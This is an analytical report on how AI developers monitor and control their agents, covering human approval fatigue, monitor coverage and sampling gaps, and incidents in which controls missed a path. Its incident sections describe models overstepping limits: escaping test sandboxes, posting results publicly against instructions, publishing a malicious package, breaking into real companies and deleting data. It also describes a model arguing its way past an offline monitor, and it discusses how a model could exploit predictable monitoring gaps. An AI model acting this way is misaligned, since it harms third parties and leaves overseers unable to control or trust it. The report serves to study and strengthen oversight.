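Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

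Auto mode, in which an AI classifier approves or blocks commands instead of the user, stopped 89 per cent of the same commands. Of the 116 it let through, the testers had refused only six, compared with about 16 if the two had missed commands independently. Adding the testers' reviews to the classifier would have raised the share stopped to just 89.6 per cent.

The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own code was at risk, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The drop over a session may also be partly because faster clickers reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. The result applies to typical clicking, not to careful review. In a small set of 52 real cases, Anthropic's classifier missed 17 per cent of the actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of critical systems with auto mode.

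Anthropic also has some data on actual harm. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users chose their mode, perhaps according to the task, and the sample excludes unflagged sessions. The comparison also lacks a group with no safeguard, so it can't show whether approval prompts are worse than no safeguard at all.

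Developers at other companies describe similar habits. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was nearly the same, 61 per cent, among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code. A team that reviews code well may therefore be much less careful about approving commands.

### Flags that reviewers dismiss

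People can also trust a monitor too little. Anthropic trains its models partly on simulated tasks, called environments, that reward success. Some environments have faults that let a model earn the reward by cheating. Automated monitors flag suspect environments, and a person decides what to do with each one.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that human reviewers dismissed some flags on training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

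The account doesn't include the number of flags the reviewers dismissed or the share of those dismissals that were wrong. Those figures would help distinguish a good process with occasional errors, such as five mistakes in a thousand dismissals, from a broken one, such as five in ten. The account also doesn't establish whether the reviewers were overloaded, had seen too many false alarms or had unclear rules.

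In the residual-risk formula, a wrongly dismissed flag lowers timely response even if the monitor's recall is high. The company may not notice the mistake, because its records will list the flag as reviewed and closed. A second person could recheck a random sample of dismissed flags, which would at least let the company estimate how often dismissals are wrong.

### Why the danger may be smaller

Experiments may exaggerate automation bias by using people who have little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers, on tasks such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Similar studies that did find bias found a much weaker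 effect.

Experts can also catch an AI's mistakes and still benefit from its help. In the randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported that 6.5 per cent of the AI's responses contained clinically significant false statements. They usually identified these, and made fewer errors overall with the AI than without it.

This is good evidence that skilled people can supervise AI on a single important case. It is weaker evidence about someone facing a long queue of flags or the fiftieth permission prompt of the day. The mammogram study also tested professionals on a familiar task and found large effects.

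None of these experiments tracks a company from when it adopts a monitor, through any loosening of permissions, to the total harm afterwards. There is strong evidence that people check badly, but little evidence that they permit more because of a monitor. By the break-even calculation, a measure does net harm if people's reaction to it adds more harm than the measure prevents. A weak early measure prevents little harm, so even a small reaction could outweigh its benefit.

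### Which remedies have worked in tests

Telling people about the gaps seems to help little, since Dissanayake and colleagues warned their participants and Jabbour and colleagues made clinicians confirm that they understood. General awareness of danger may not help much either. Among the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 70 per cent of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. Heavier use of agents didn't explain the difference. A company should still list the surfaces it doesn't monitor, but it shouldn't count the list as protection.

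Rewards for accuracy have had mixed results. In one experiment with 863 people, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points when nothing was at stake. Raising the stakes recovered about 6 of those points. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found no consistent benefit from bonuses when 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports.

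The effort required to disagree mattered more. Beck and colleagues required some participants to correct any error they flagged, which made them more likely to accept wrong figures. A company that makes engineers write a justification each time they reject an agent's command may therefore get fewer rejections. It would do better to let them reject a command with one click and have someone else follow up.

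Asking users fewer, more substantial questions may also help. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans but only 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans. It doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger in them, because users can also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

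The most promising remedy is to show people their own misses. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how well their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent, mainly because their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and participants' confidence barely changed.

Seeing the checks fail may make people more alert only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though only six people were in that second group. Across all the tasks, seeing a visible failure first made no difference. If alertness does fade this quickly, an annual exercise would do very little.

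Every week, the example company could plant a harmless but plainly wrong request among the real ones everywhere people approve actions, and promptly tell reviewers whether they caught it. Anthropic used much the same method, without the feedback, to measure its testers. Even if the planted requests didn't make anyone more careful, the company would learn its reviewers' actual catch rate before deciding whether to give the agents more freedom.

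## What AI developers have monitored, and in what order

Companies that build AI models also run large numbers of agents, and they usually give new models to their own staff before customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough to show roughly which measures they adopted first. Both put offline monitors on their coding agents early, but they extended controls that could stop an agent mid-task to much of their agents' activity only after something had gone wrong. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, which cover only what they chose to disclose.

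### OpenAI: almost all coding traffic, after the fact

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was monitoring 99.9 per cent of its internal coding-agent traffic. The monitor ran on one of the company's most powerful models and read each conversation in full, including the agent's written reasoning and its tool calls. The system sent the more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes.

By then OpenAI had run the monitor for five months, on tens of millions of coding sessions, according to IT Brief Australia, which means it started around October 2025. About 1,000 conversations triggered an alert of moderate severity, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity.

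A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can handle, so a quick response is plausible. But the alerts covered at most about one session in 20,000, so the monitor's usefulness depends heavily on what it misses. As evidence of its recall, OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately. That is a fairly easy test, because employees can report only what they notice.

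A monitor with a thirty-minute delay can interrupt a slow leak of documents, but it cannot stop an agent from deleting a dataset. OpenAI hoped to shorten the delay, which could eventually let the monitor check actions before they ran.

The unmonitored 0.1 per cent came mainly from bespoke or local setups, such as an agent that an engineer customizes and runs on her own machine. If the same percentage applied to sessions, 20 million monitored sessions would imply about 20,000 unmonitored ones. The figure doesn't separate agents with ordinary permissions from those with unusually broad ones. It also covers only internal coding traffic, so it excludes agents doing other kinds of work.

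### A pause to build a monitor that could intervene

A few months later, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which the company told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. After about an hour, the model got out of its sandbox and published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries in the same public contest cited it.

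Monitoring helped OpenAI find problems like this, but it didn't prevent the upload. The company paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and gave users a clearer view of what the agent was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session as it develops and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue. In the GitHub case, such a monitor would have had an hour to pause the session.

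OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gave no counts, and a replayed session doesn't always unfold as the original did. In one of the missed cases, the agent issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The outcome was mild partly by luck, because the command timed out.

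OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the pause but objected that OpenAI hadn't explained why its earlier system caught the problem only afterwards. He also doubts that monitoring can contain a model that keeps trying to get round restrictions as it becomes more capable. The pause is the most useful part of this case for deciding the order of adoption. While access was off, OpenAI lost some useful work because it lacked the control, but it faced no further risk from that model.

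In August, OpenAI tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal security testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. OpenAI already had sandboxes before these changes.

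### Anthropic: from a tenth of commands to most agent use

Anthropic was already running an offline monitor on Claude Code when it wrote a pilot risk report about its models of summer 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the monitor ran on at least 10 per cent of Claude Code's edits and commands for more than 90 per cent of employees. It covered more actions than that, because each check also included earlier actions in the session. A small minority of staff had opted out, some because they handled customer data that the monitor couldn't yet protect adequately. Some internal surfaces had no automatic monitoring at all. Anthropic also had sandboxes and automatic blocks by then, but only for some of its coding agents.

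By early April staff were also making heavy use of Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that they let work with less supervision. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes two monitors for the internal traffic of most users. One reads only what the model writes, including its reasoning. The other also reads the prompt, which contains the user's request and the session so far. The calculation in the right-hand column below assumes that the system picks each exchange independently.

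| What the monitor reads | Traffic that the share refers to | Share read | Chance of reading at least one of 20 such exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | Outputs with written reasoning, from the most common agent tools | All | 100% |
| Output only | Other outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 64% |
| Prompt and output | Exchanges in which an agent acts, from the most common agent tools | 25% | 99.7% |
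| Prompt and output | Other requests from internal programs, with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 4% |
| Prompt and output | All traffic | 0.02% | 0.4% |

The second monitor also reads everything the first one flags, so an agent in one of the common tools is very likely to have some of its work read in context. If a researcher writes her own program to run an agent and the first monitor flags nothing, the second has only about a 4 per cent chance of sampling any of 20 exchanges.

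These rates hardly changed over the next three months. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the same percentages for the company's second risk report, which covers events up to mid-July. The second monitor now used a newer model, and roughly half of the text from agent tools passed through it at some point. Offline monitoring still left out some employees and some work on sensitive computing clusters.

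The April system also excluded reinforcement learning and most evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Reinforcement learning had its own monitoring, which Anthropic warned might miss rare incidents. The company kept records of all its reinforcement learning sessions and most evaluations, so staff could investigate later if they had a reason to.

That reason came in July, when Anthropic found that models under evaluation had reached real computer systems, the earliest about three months before, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, but it gave no percentage, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown. It had also built a classifier that checks for attempts to leave an evaluation's test environment. When it finds one, it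 blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar classifier now covers higher-risk reinforcement learning. Anthropic is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which may eventually matter more than a higher sampling rate.

### More flags than people can read

As Anthropic expanded its monitoring, the number of flags grew much faster than the number of human reviews. In February the monitor flagged about 10,000 cases a week, and a researcher read about 20 transcripts a week, or one for every 500 flags. By April people were reading about 50 a week, or one for every 2,000 flags, based on the flag count that Pistillo and colleagues report.

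Software chooses which cases reach a person, so the result depends on how well it chooses. Anthropic tested this by adding five transcripts from a security exercise to a day of real traffic, and the filters passed on four of them. With only five cases, the true rate at which the filters pass on such transcripts could be anywhere from about 30 to 99 per cent. Anthropic also updates the filters regularly without measuring how many harmful cases the updated filters discard.

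The filters have already missed some real harm. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of cluster jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a reviewer through the system, probably because Anthropic had designed the second stage to look for much more serious dangers. In the residual-risk formula, coverage and recall were sufficient in these two cases, but timely response was zero. A company mainly concerned with ordinary accidents would need to set its filters differently.

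After a person confirms a problem, Anthropic's staff report it on the company's internal Slack and decide how much effort to put into investigating it. They give more attention to major problems than to rare failures with no clear path to serious harm. The April account of this process includes no deadline like OpenAI's 30 minutes, and Anthropic had not tested how well the investigations work.

### When a gap acts like lower recall

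Anthropic acknowledged in April that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. But it argued that they were closer to "a fixed reduction in classifier recall" than to a weakness that Mythos Preview would exploit.

Under the residual-risk formula, a monitor that reads 80 per cent of activity and flags 90 per cent of the harmful cases in it is equivalent to one that reads everything and flags 72 per cent. Both flag 72 per cent of all harmful cases, as long as harmful actions are spread evenly over the monitored and unmonitored activity.

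The equivalence is especially valuable if a model misbehaves repeatedly. If the monitor has a 72 per cent chance of flagging each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 92 per cent chance of flagging at least one of two attempts and a 98 per cent chance of flagging at least one of three. If the model makes every attempt where it is not monitored, the chance is zero however many it makes.

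Anthropic had some evidence that Mythos Preview couldn't do this. When staff asked the model to guess the most important weaknesses in the monitoring, it didn't name the real ones. It also got no feedback on what the monitors flagged. An outside tester from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, spent three weeks attacking the system. The best human-devised strategy cut detection to roughly zero. But the monitor did well against 14 of 15 groups of model-written attacks, although the model had received varying amounts of information about that strategy.

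Another part of the argument is weaker. Anthropic expects that a model which attacks once will probably attack again, giving the monitor several chances to catch it. Its calculation assumes a model that has many opportunities and attacks at each with the same small probability, chosen to maximise its chance of attacking exactly once. Such a model attacks exactly once only about 37 per cent of the time, but the other 63 per cent includes the cases in which it never attacks.

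| Number of attacks | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Exactly one | 37% |
| Two or more | 26% |

In 58 per cent of the cases where this model attacks at all, it attacks only once (0.37 / 0.63, before rounding). The argument works better for a model with a stronger tendency to attack, because it would usually attack repeatedly. A model with a weaker tendency would nearly always give the monitor just one chance.

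The fixed-loss argument would fail if a model learned where the gaps were. It might find them described in a prompt or in its training data, which is why Anthropic left the details out of the public version. A knowledgeable adversary could also plant instructions in the training data. Anthropic acknowledges that its measures "rely to a significant extent on security by obscurity", and that this protection will probably weaken as models get better at working out how people monitor them.

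Even if no model looks for a gap, the argument can also fail because the unmonitored activity is more dangerous, as on the example company's contractor platform. Cyber security evaluations are a fairly good example. Anthropic runs them many thousands of times, with some safeguards turned off, on tasks that reward persistence. Its main monitoring system didn't cover most evaluations, so the loss from that gap was probably much larger than their share of activity would suggest.

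Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related objection in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic takes some comfort from having seen no sign of serious hidden misbehaviour, but it discovered the July incidents only when it reviewed old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. An absence of warnings is therefore good evidence only about activity that someone was reading at the time.

Even where the argument holds, it applies only to detection. Anthropic calls offline monitoring unsuitable for irreversible actions and relies on other controls for those.

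### METR's assessment of four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether the companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

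METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. It considered the existing safeguards when judging opportunity. So in METR's view, the companies' monitoring and security could not reliably rule out a small rogue deployment, even while OpenAI was reporting 99.9 per cent coverage of its coding traffic.

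The two findings are compatible, because a coverage figure leaves out agents the company doesn't know about. Against this danger, the example company would probably gain more from regularly checking its cluster for jobs with no known owner than from reading a larger sample of sessions in the coding tool.

The assessment can't show which company had the better rollout. METR tried not to invite comparisons, and each company could remove non-public information or withdraw without anyone announcing it. The assessment also covers a single month, before most of the changes OpenAI and Anthropic made in the summer. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months as models improved, so unchanged monitoring would protect less.

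### What the companies had planned in public

Late in 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, checked whether eight developers had public plans for controlling models that might work against them. It found none at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Google DeepMind had an early sketch without technical details. The Chinese developer Z.ai had published no plan either, but told the institute that it kept staff on emergency duty around the clock, had held a full drill within the past year, and could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours.

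Although neither had a public plan, Anthropic and OpenAI were both reading their coding agents' sessions by the end of that year. In its answer, Z.ai described its readiness to respond but not how it would learn that something was wrong.

The three leading Western developers had published conditions for adding safeguards, but no order for adopting them. OpenAI's framework required protection against misaligned models in large-scale internal use once a model reached a "High" level of cybersecurity risk. Its examples included AI monitors, human approval, readable reasoning and logs that nobody can edit, but it did not rank them. Google DeepMind planned to monitor models' reasoning automatically once they could reason well enough to undermine human control. Anthropic promised that, once AI could fully do the work of its junior researchers, it would make a case that it had reduced the risks to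 an acceptable level.

The advantage of tying a safeguard to a capability is that, in principle, the safeguard is in place before the danger arises. CMMC similarly keeps sensitive contracts from companies that lack essential security controls. But the developer has to recognise when a model has reached the capability, and the condition doesn't specify which surface to protect first.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to misalignment and internal deployment, but notes that outsiders cannot tell which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Elsewhere it recommends evaluating the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. OpenAI's 2026 pause came after staff had begun using the model, although the company had kept access limited.

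### Did the order follow risk, volume or ease?

Anthropic's sampling partly follows risk, since it reads a much larger share of the exchanges in which an agent acts than of ordinary traffic. Coding agents were also a sensible place to start. Anthropic argued in February that its models tend to get many of their most powerful permissions inside the company first, where they can affect research, code and computing clusters.

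Among agents that use tools, though, the rate depends mainly on how common the tool is. The second monitor's sampling rate is 25 per cent for the common tools and 0.2 per cent for other internal programs, a 125-fold difference. An agent in a custom program is unlikely to be 125 times less dangerous. Anthropic said that small unsupervised prototypes usually had restricted permissions, which justifies some of the difference but probably not all of it.

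Volume of use and ease of connection explain the pattern better. Connecting one popular tool to a monitor brings in thousands of sessions, while each custom program may need separate work. This would also explain why OpenAI left out local setups. The disclosures can't show whether volume or ease mattered more, because the busiest tool is usually also the easiest to connect.

Neither explains why Anthropic left most of its own evaluations unmonitored. It ran them in large numbers and already kept most of the transcripts, so it could have run a monitor on them. Anthropic admits it largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It seems to have misjudged the risk by trusting the sandbox too much. Evaluations by outside organisations were harder to monitor because they ran on other people's systems. Volume doesn't explain every gap elsewhere either, since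 the platform in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* was very busy.

Anthropic did put risk first in one important area, security. By February it was protecting its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, by limiting outgoing data and requiring a second employee to approve access. A company can't undo the theft of its weights, so preventing theft makes more sense than monitoring for it. In April, before it knew of the evaluation incidents, Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems. It designed much of this protection against human attackers, but the limits also restrict agents.

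The timing of the newer blocking controls follows incidents more closely than any of the three. OpenAI added a monitor that could pause a session after its model had ignored restrictions, and both companies strengthened the isolation of their tests after models had reached outside systems. This resembles Böhme and Moore's strategy of waiting to see where attacks fall. It worked as well as it did because both companies had kept records they could learn from, but controls added afterward could not undo the publication of results by OpenAI's model.

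The developers' choices are weak evidence that the example company should start with an offline monitor on its busiest coding tool. Like BSIMM's counts, they show what companies did, and no company has published a comparison with a different order. OpenAI and Anthropic could also retrain a model that misbehaved or withdraw it from their staff. A company that buys its agents from a supplier can switch them off but can't retrain the underlying model, so it has to rely more on limiting what the agents can reach.

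## Incidents in which a control did not cover the path used

A limit on what agents can reach works only if it covers every route they might take. Incident reports are the best evidence of how routes get left out, because investigators can often trace what happened and what people thought was protecting them. A company can use the reports to look for similar gaps of its own, but not to estimate how often partial protection fails. If a hundred companies each left one surface unmonitored for a year and five suffered harm there, the public might read about those five, but it would not hear about the other 95 or about the harm that monitors prevented on the surfaces they did cover.

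### Anthropic's contractor platforms

In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers that block help with building biological weapons. From then until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and give feedback on their answers. According to The Next Web, which quotes Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rating a fixed set of answers.

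A single flag, meant only for internal use, caused the gap. Traffic from the platforms carried this flag, which switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught. If a contractor asked for something dangerous, the request went through and no reviewer received an alert. Anthropic kept the raw transcripts, but nobody had a reason to review them.

Anthropic had left the vetting of the contractors behind this traffic to the vendors that supplied them, even though treating the traffic as internal implied that it knew who they were. Many vendors' checks couldn't have stopped even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that such a person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example in red-teaming, where people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

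Anthropic also missed the gap in its February 2026 risk report, which didn't count the contractor platforms as a surface. Anthropic had meant the report to go beyond the analysis it publishes with each new model. It has since raised its rating of the risk as of February from very low to low.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search for harmful biological content in everything people had typed on the platforms.

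| Source of the transcript | Flagged as high risk | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Neither | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | |

The staff who read the transcripts found a few conversations that could have served either harmless or harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

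That is fairly reassuring, but the transcripts of an attacker who had taken a red-teaming job would probably be among the 378, and staff read only 8 per cent of those. If three of the 378 were the attacker's, a random sample of 30 had about a 22 per cent chance of including at least one.

Short conversations are also less reassuring than they seem, because the average contractor took part in about 2,660 exchanges and could have spread a project over many sessions. Anthropic makes a similar point in arguing for keeping customers' data longer. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that the parts of a dangerous project can look harmless one at a time, and that Anthropic has caught several attacks only by looking across many requests. A search that scores each transcript separately could miss such a project.

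Anthropic could have found the gap in the first week by testing every surface with a request that the classifiers should block. Counting flags would have worked almost as well. The later search flagged an average of three to four transcripts a day, so a month with 12 million exchanges and no flags should have looked wrong.

### One setting, two layers

One setting switched off both blocking and logging, which are nominally separate layers of protection, so logging was missing whenever blocking was.

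A company may have good reasons to exempt some people, such as staff who test the safeguards, from blocking. But the company most needs to record these people's sessions, because nothing in them will be blocked. The example company could design its exemptions so that turning off a blocking control automatically turns on full logging and each exemption expires unless someone renews it.

The contractor platforms had a second failure that their own monitoring didn't catch. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets a program use the company's models. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could use without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which is excellent by the usual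 measure but doesn't count the two weeks of access before the tip. A company that measures its response time from the first alert will overestimate how quickly it responds whenever the alert comes late.

### Agents that nobody was recording

Anthropic's August report also describes agents that deleted cluster jobs while outside the monitoring system. The failure was different in the two deletions by Mythos Preview, which a monitor flagged but no reviewer saw.

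Anthropic recorded and monitored most employees' use of agents, and agents normally had to pass permission checks before taking risky actions. In one incident, an employee whose sessions weren't monitored gave an agent a loosely defined task on a cluster that held highly sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started more agents with their permission checks switched off. Those agents were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

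According to the same commentary, nobody had revisited the old instructions. They may have seemed harmless when written, perhaps for a less capable agent or a less sensitive cluster. The new agents inherited both the employee's missing monitoring and the skipped checks, each of which was a gap in one control.

People discovered the problem only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no record to confirm this. If the agent had copied the sensitive material instead, the company might never have found out. For the same reason, incident reports probably overrepresent accidents with visible effects.

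Searching the company's stored instructions for the option that skips permission checks would have exposed part of the gap. The example company could go further and have the cluster refuse any job from an agent whose session isn't being logged. An engineer not covered by the monitoring would then learn of the gap on the first attempt, before any agent had used the cluster.

Anthropic thinks the blocking controls it now has would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. But its monitoring of its most sensitive clusters is still incomplete, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out, so the company might again have no record to explain a similar accident.

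### A test environment with an open door

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well it can attack computer systems. One common test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic runs these tests without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because the aim is to see what the model can do. The main control was therefore the test environment, which was supposed to have no connection to the internet.

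An outside company, Irregular, built the environments involved in the incidents. A misconfiguration left the internet connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that neither company knew this. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. It announced three incidents in July and added a fourth in a later assessment (Anthropic, 2026).

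| Model | How it found real systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Came across them after it was unable to abort its task | Broke into third parties' systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Found a real company with the same name as its fictional target | Took user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | Used credentials from one of the 15 systems that ran the package to enter a security company's database |
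| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets when it couldn't reach the intended one | Broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised that the target was real |

The models' reasoning incorporated Anthropic's mistaken belief about the connection. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures. After further study, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing and that their behaviour was reckless.

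Better instructions might have helped some of the models. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 session with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 mostly continued when Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now advises testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. For a model like Mythos 5, though, closing the connection would have been far more reliable than rewording the instructions.

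Anthropic found the gap because of a similar problem at OpenAI. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and reached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic started searching its own transcripts and halted all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

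Trying to load a public web page from inside the environment could have exposed the open connection before the first test. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the network settings before every evaluation and to have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision. It also asks them to confirm that the challenge can be solved, because agents that can't complete a task tend to look for other ways to do it. Opus 4.7 and the internal research model both turned to the real internet after having trouble reaching their fictional targets.

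Sampling transcripts would have been a less reliable way to find the gap. The three incidents announced in July involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. A monitor that read a random tenth of those runs would have had a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the six, and would have read them after the damage was done.

Some tests need a real internet connection, so checking that the environment is sealed can't protect them. In late July the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave several models internet access and ran one challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, a model took unauthorised action against real targets. The institute lacked a control that could stop a model when it went beyond its assigned targets.

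### Which monitors would have caught them

Anthropic tested several of its newer safeguards on the incidents.

| Safeguard | Result on the three main incidents |
|---|---|
| New monitors that can block actions during a test | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cyber filters from the released model Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto mode's classifiers from Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
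| New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |

The offline monitor's miss is the most informative result. The monitor read the transcript in which Mythos 5 argued that the internet was simulated, and it accepted the argument. It covered the whole session but relied on the account of the agent it was checking. A simple record of network connections would have shown traffic to public addresses whatever the model had written. This gives the example company a reason to add at least one check that doesn't rely on an agent's own explanation.

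The good results should be read with some caution because Anthropic already knew what it was looking for and developed some of these monitors in response to the incidents. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar objected that while Anthropic withheld the logs, nobody outside the company could evaluate its claim that production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can examine that case, and it has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

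### Searching the records afterwards

Stored transcripts let Anthropic investigate the contractor platforms and the evaluations months later. They didn't prevent any of the harm, but they gave the company a way to find victims who didn't know they had been attacked. The deleted cluster jobs were much harder to investigate because the record of them was missing.

Anthropic was in a hurry to disclose any incidents, so it used an AI agent for its first search of the evaluation transcripts. The agent missed a set from evaluations that also had internet access. Staff noticed these transcripts in August while gathering records for METR, and found the incident from January. It had gone undetected for about seven months, more than twice as long as the earliest case in the original announcement.

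Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, to Claude for a closer reading. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known cases again is a useful test of the method, but it can't rule out incidents that left none of those signs.

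A company has to keep its records long enough for this to work. Anthropic is moving towards keeping customer data from its most capable models for 30 days, which some customers may resist for privacy reasons. If Anthropic had kept its own evaluation transcripts for only 30 days, it would have lost the evidence from January long before it began looking. The example company could reasonably keep customer data for a short time and records of its own agents' commands and network connections for a year or more.

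A company also needs a reason to check its records. Outside events prompted both of Anthropic's discoveries in its evaluation records, but a fixed schedule would be more dependable. The example company could, for instance, search its logs once a month for connections to unknown addresses and for agents running without permission checks.

### Equifax: an inspection device that stopped inspecting

Older computer security cases have the advantage of official investigations. In 2017 attackers stole personal data on about 148 million people from Equifax, a US credit reporting company. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, and the staff of the House Oversight Committee both published accounts of the breach in 2018.

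Equifax had a device that could decrypt network traffic and inspect it for signs of an attack. The device needed a valid digital certificate to do this, and after the certificate expired, encrypted traffic passed through uninspected. The GAO reported that the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach, while House investigators found that the device had been inactive for 19 months.

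The attackers entered Equifax through an online portal where consumers could dispute errors in their credit records. The portal ran software with a known flaw. Equifax had told staff to install the fix, but its mailing list was out of date and the message didn't reach the people responsible for the portal. A scan then failed to find the flaw. Equifax also had a device in place to inspect the traffic, but it wasn't protecting the portal either.

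On 29 July 2017, about 11 weeks after the attackers got in, staff installed a new certificate and quickly noticed suspicious traffic. This is unusually good evidence of what the device could do, because the attack went undetected until the device started working. It doesn't show how much data Equifax would have protected with a valid certificate from the beginning, since the company would still have had to respond in time.

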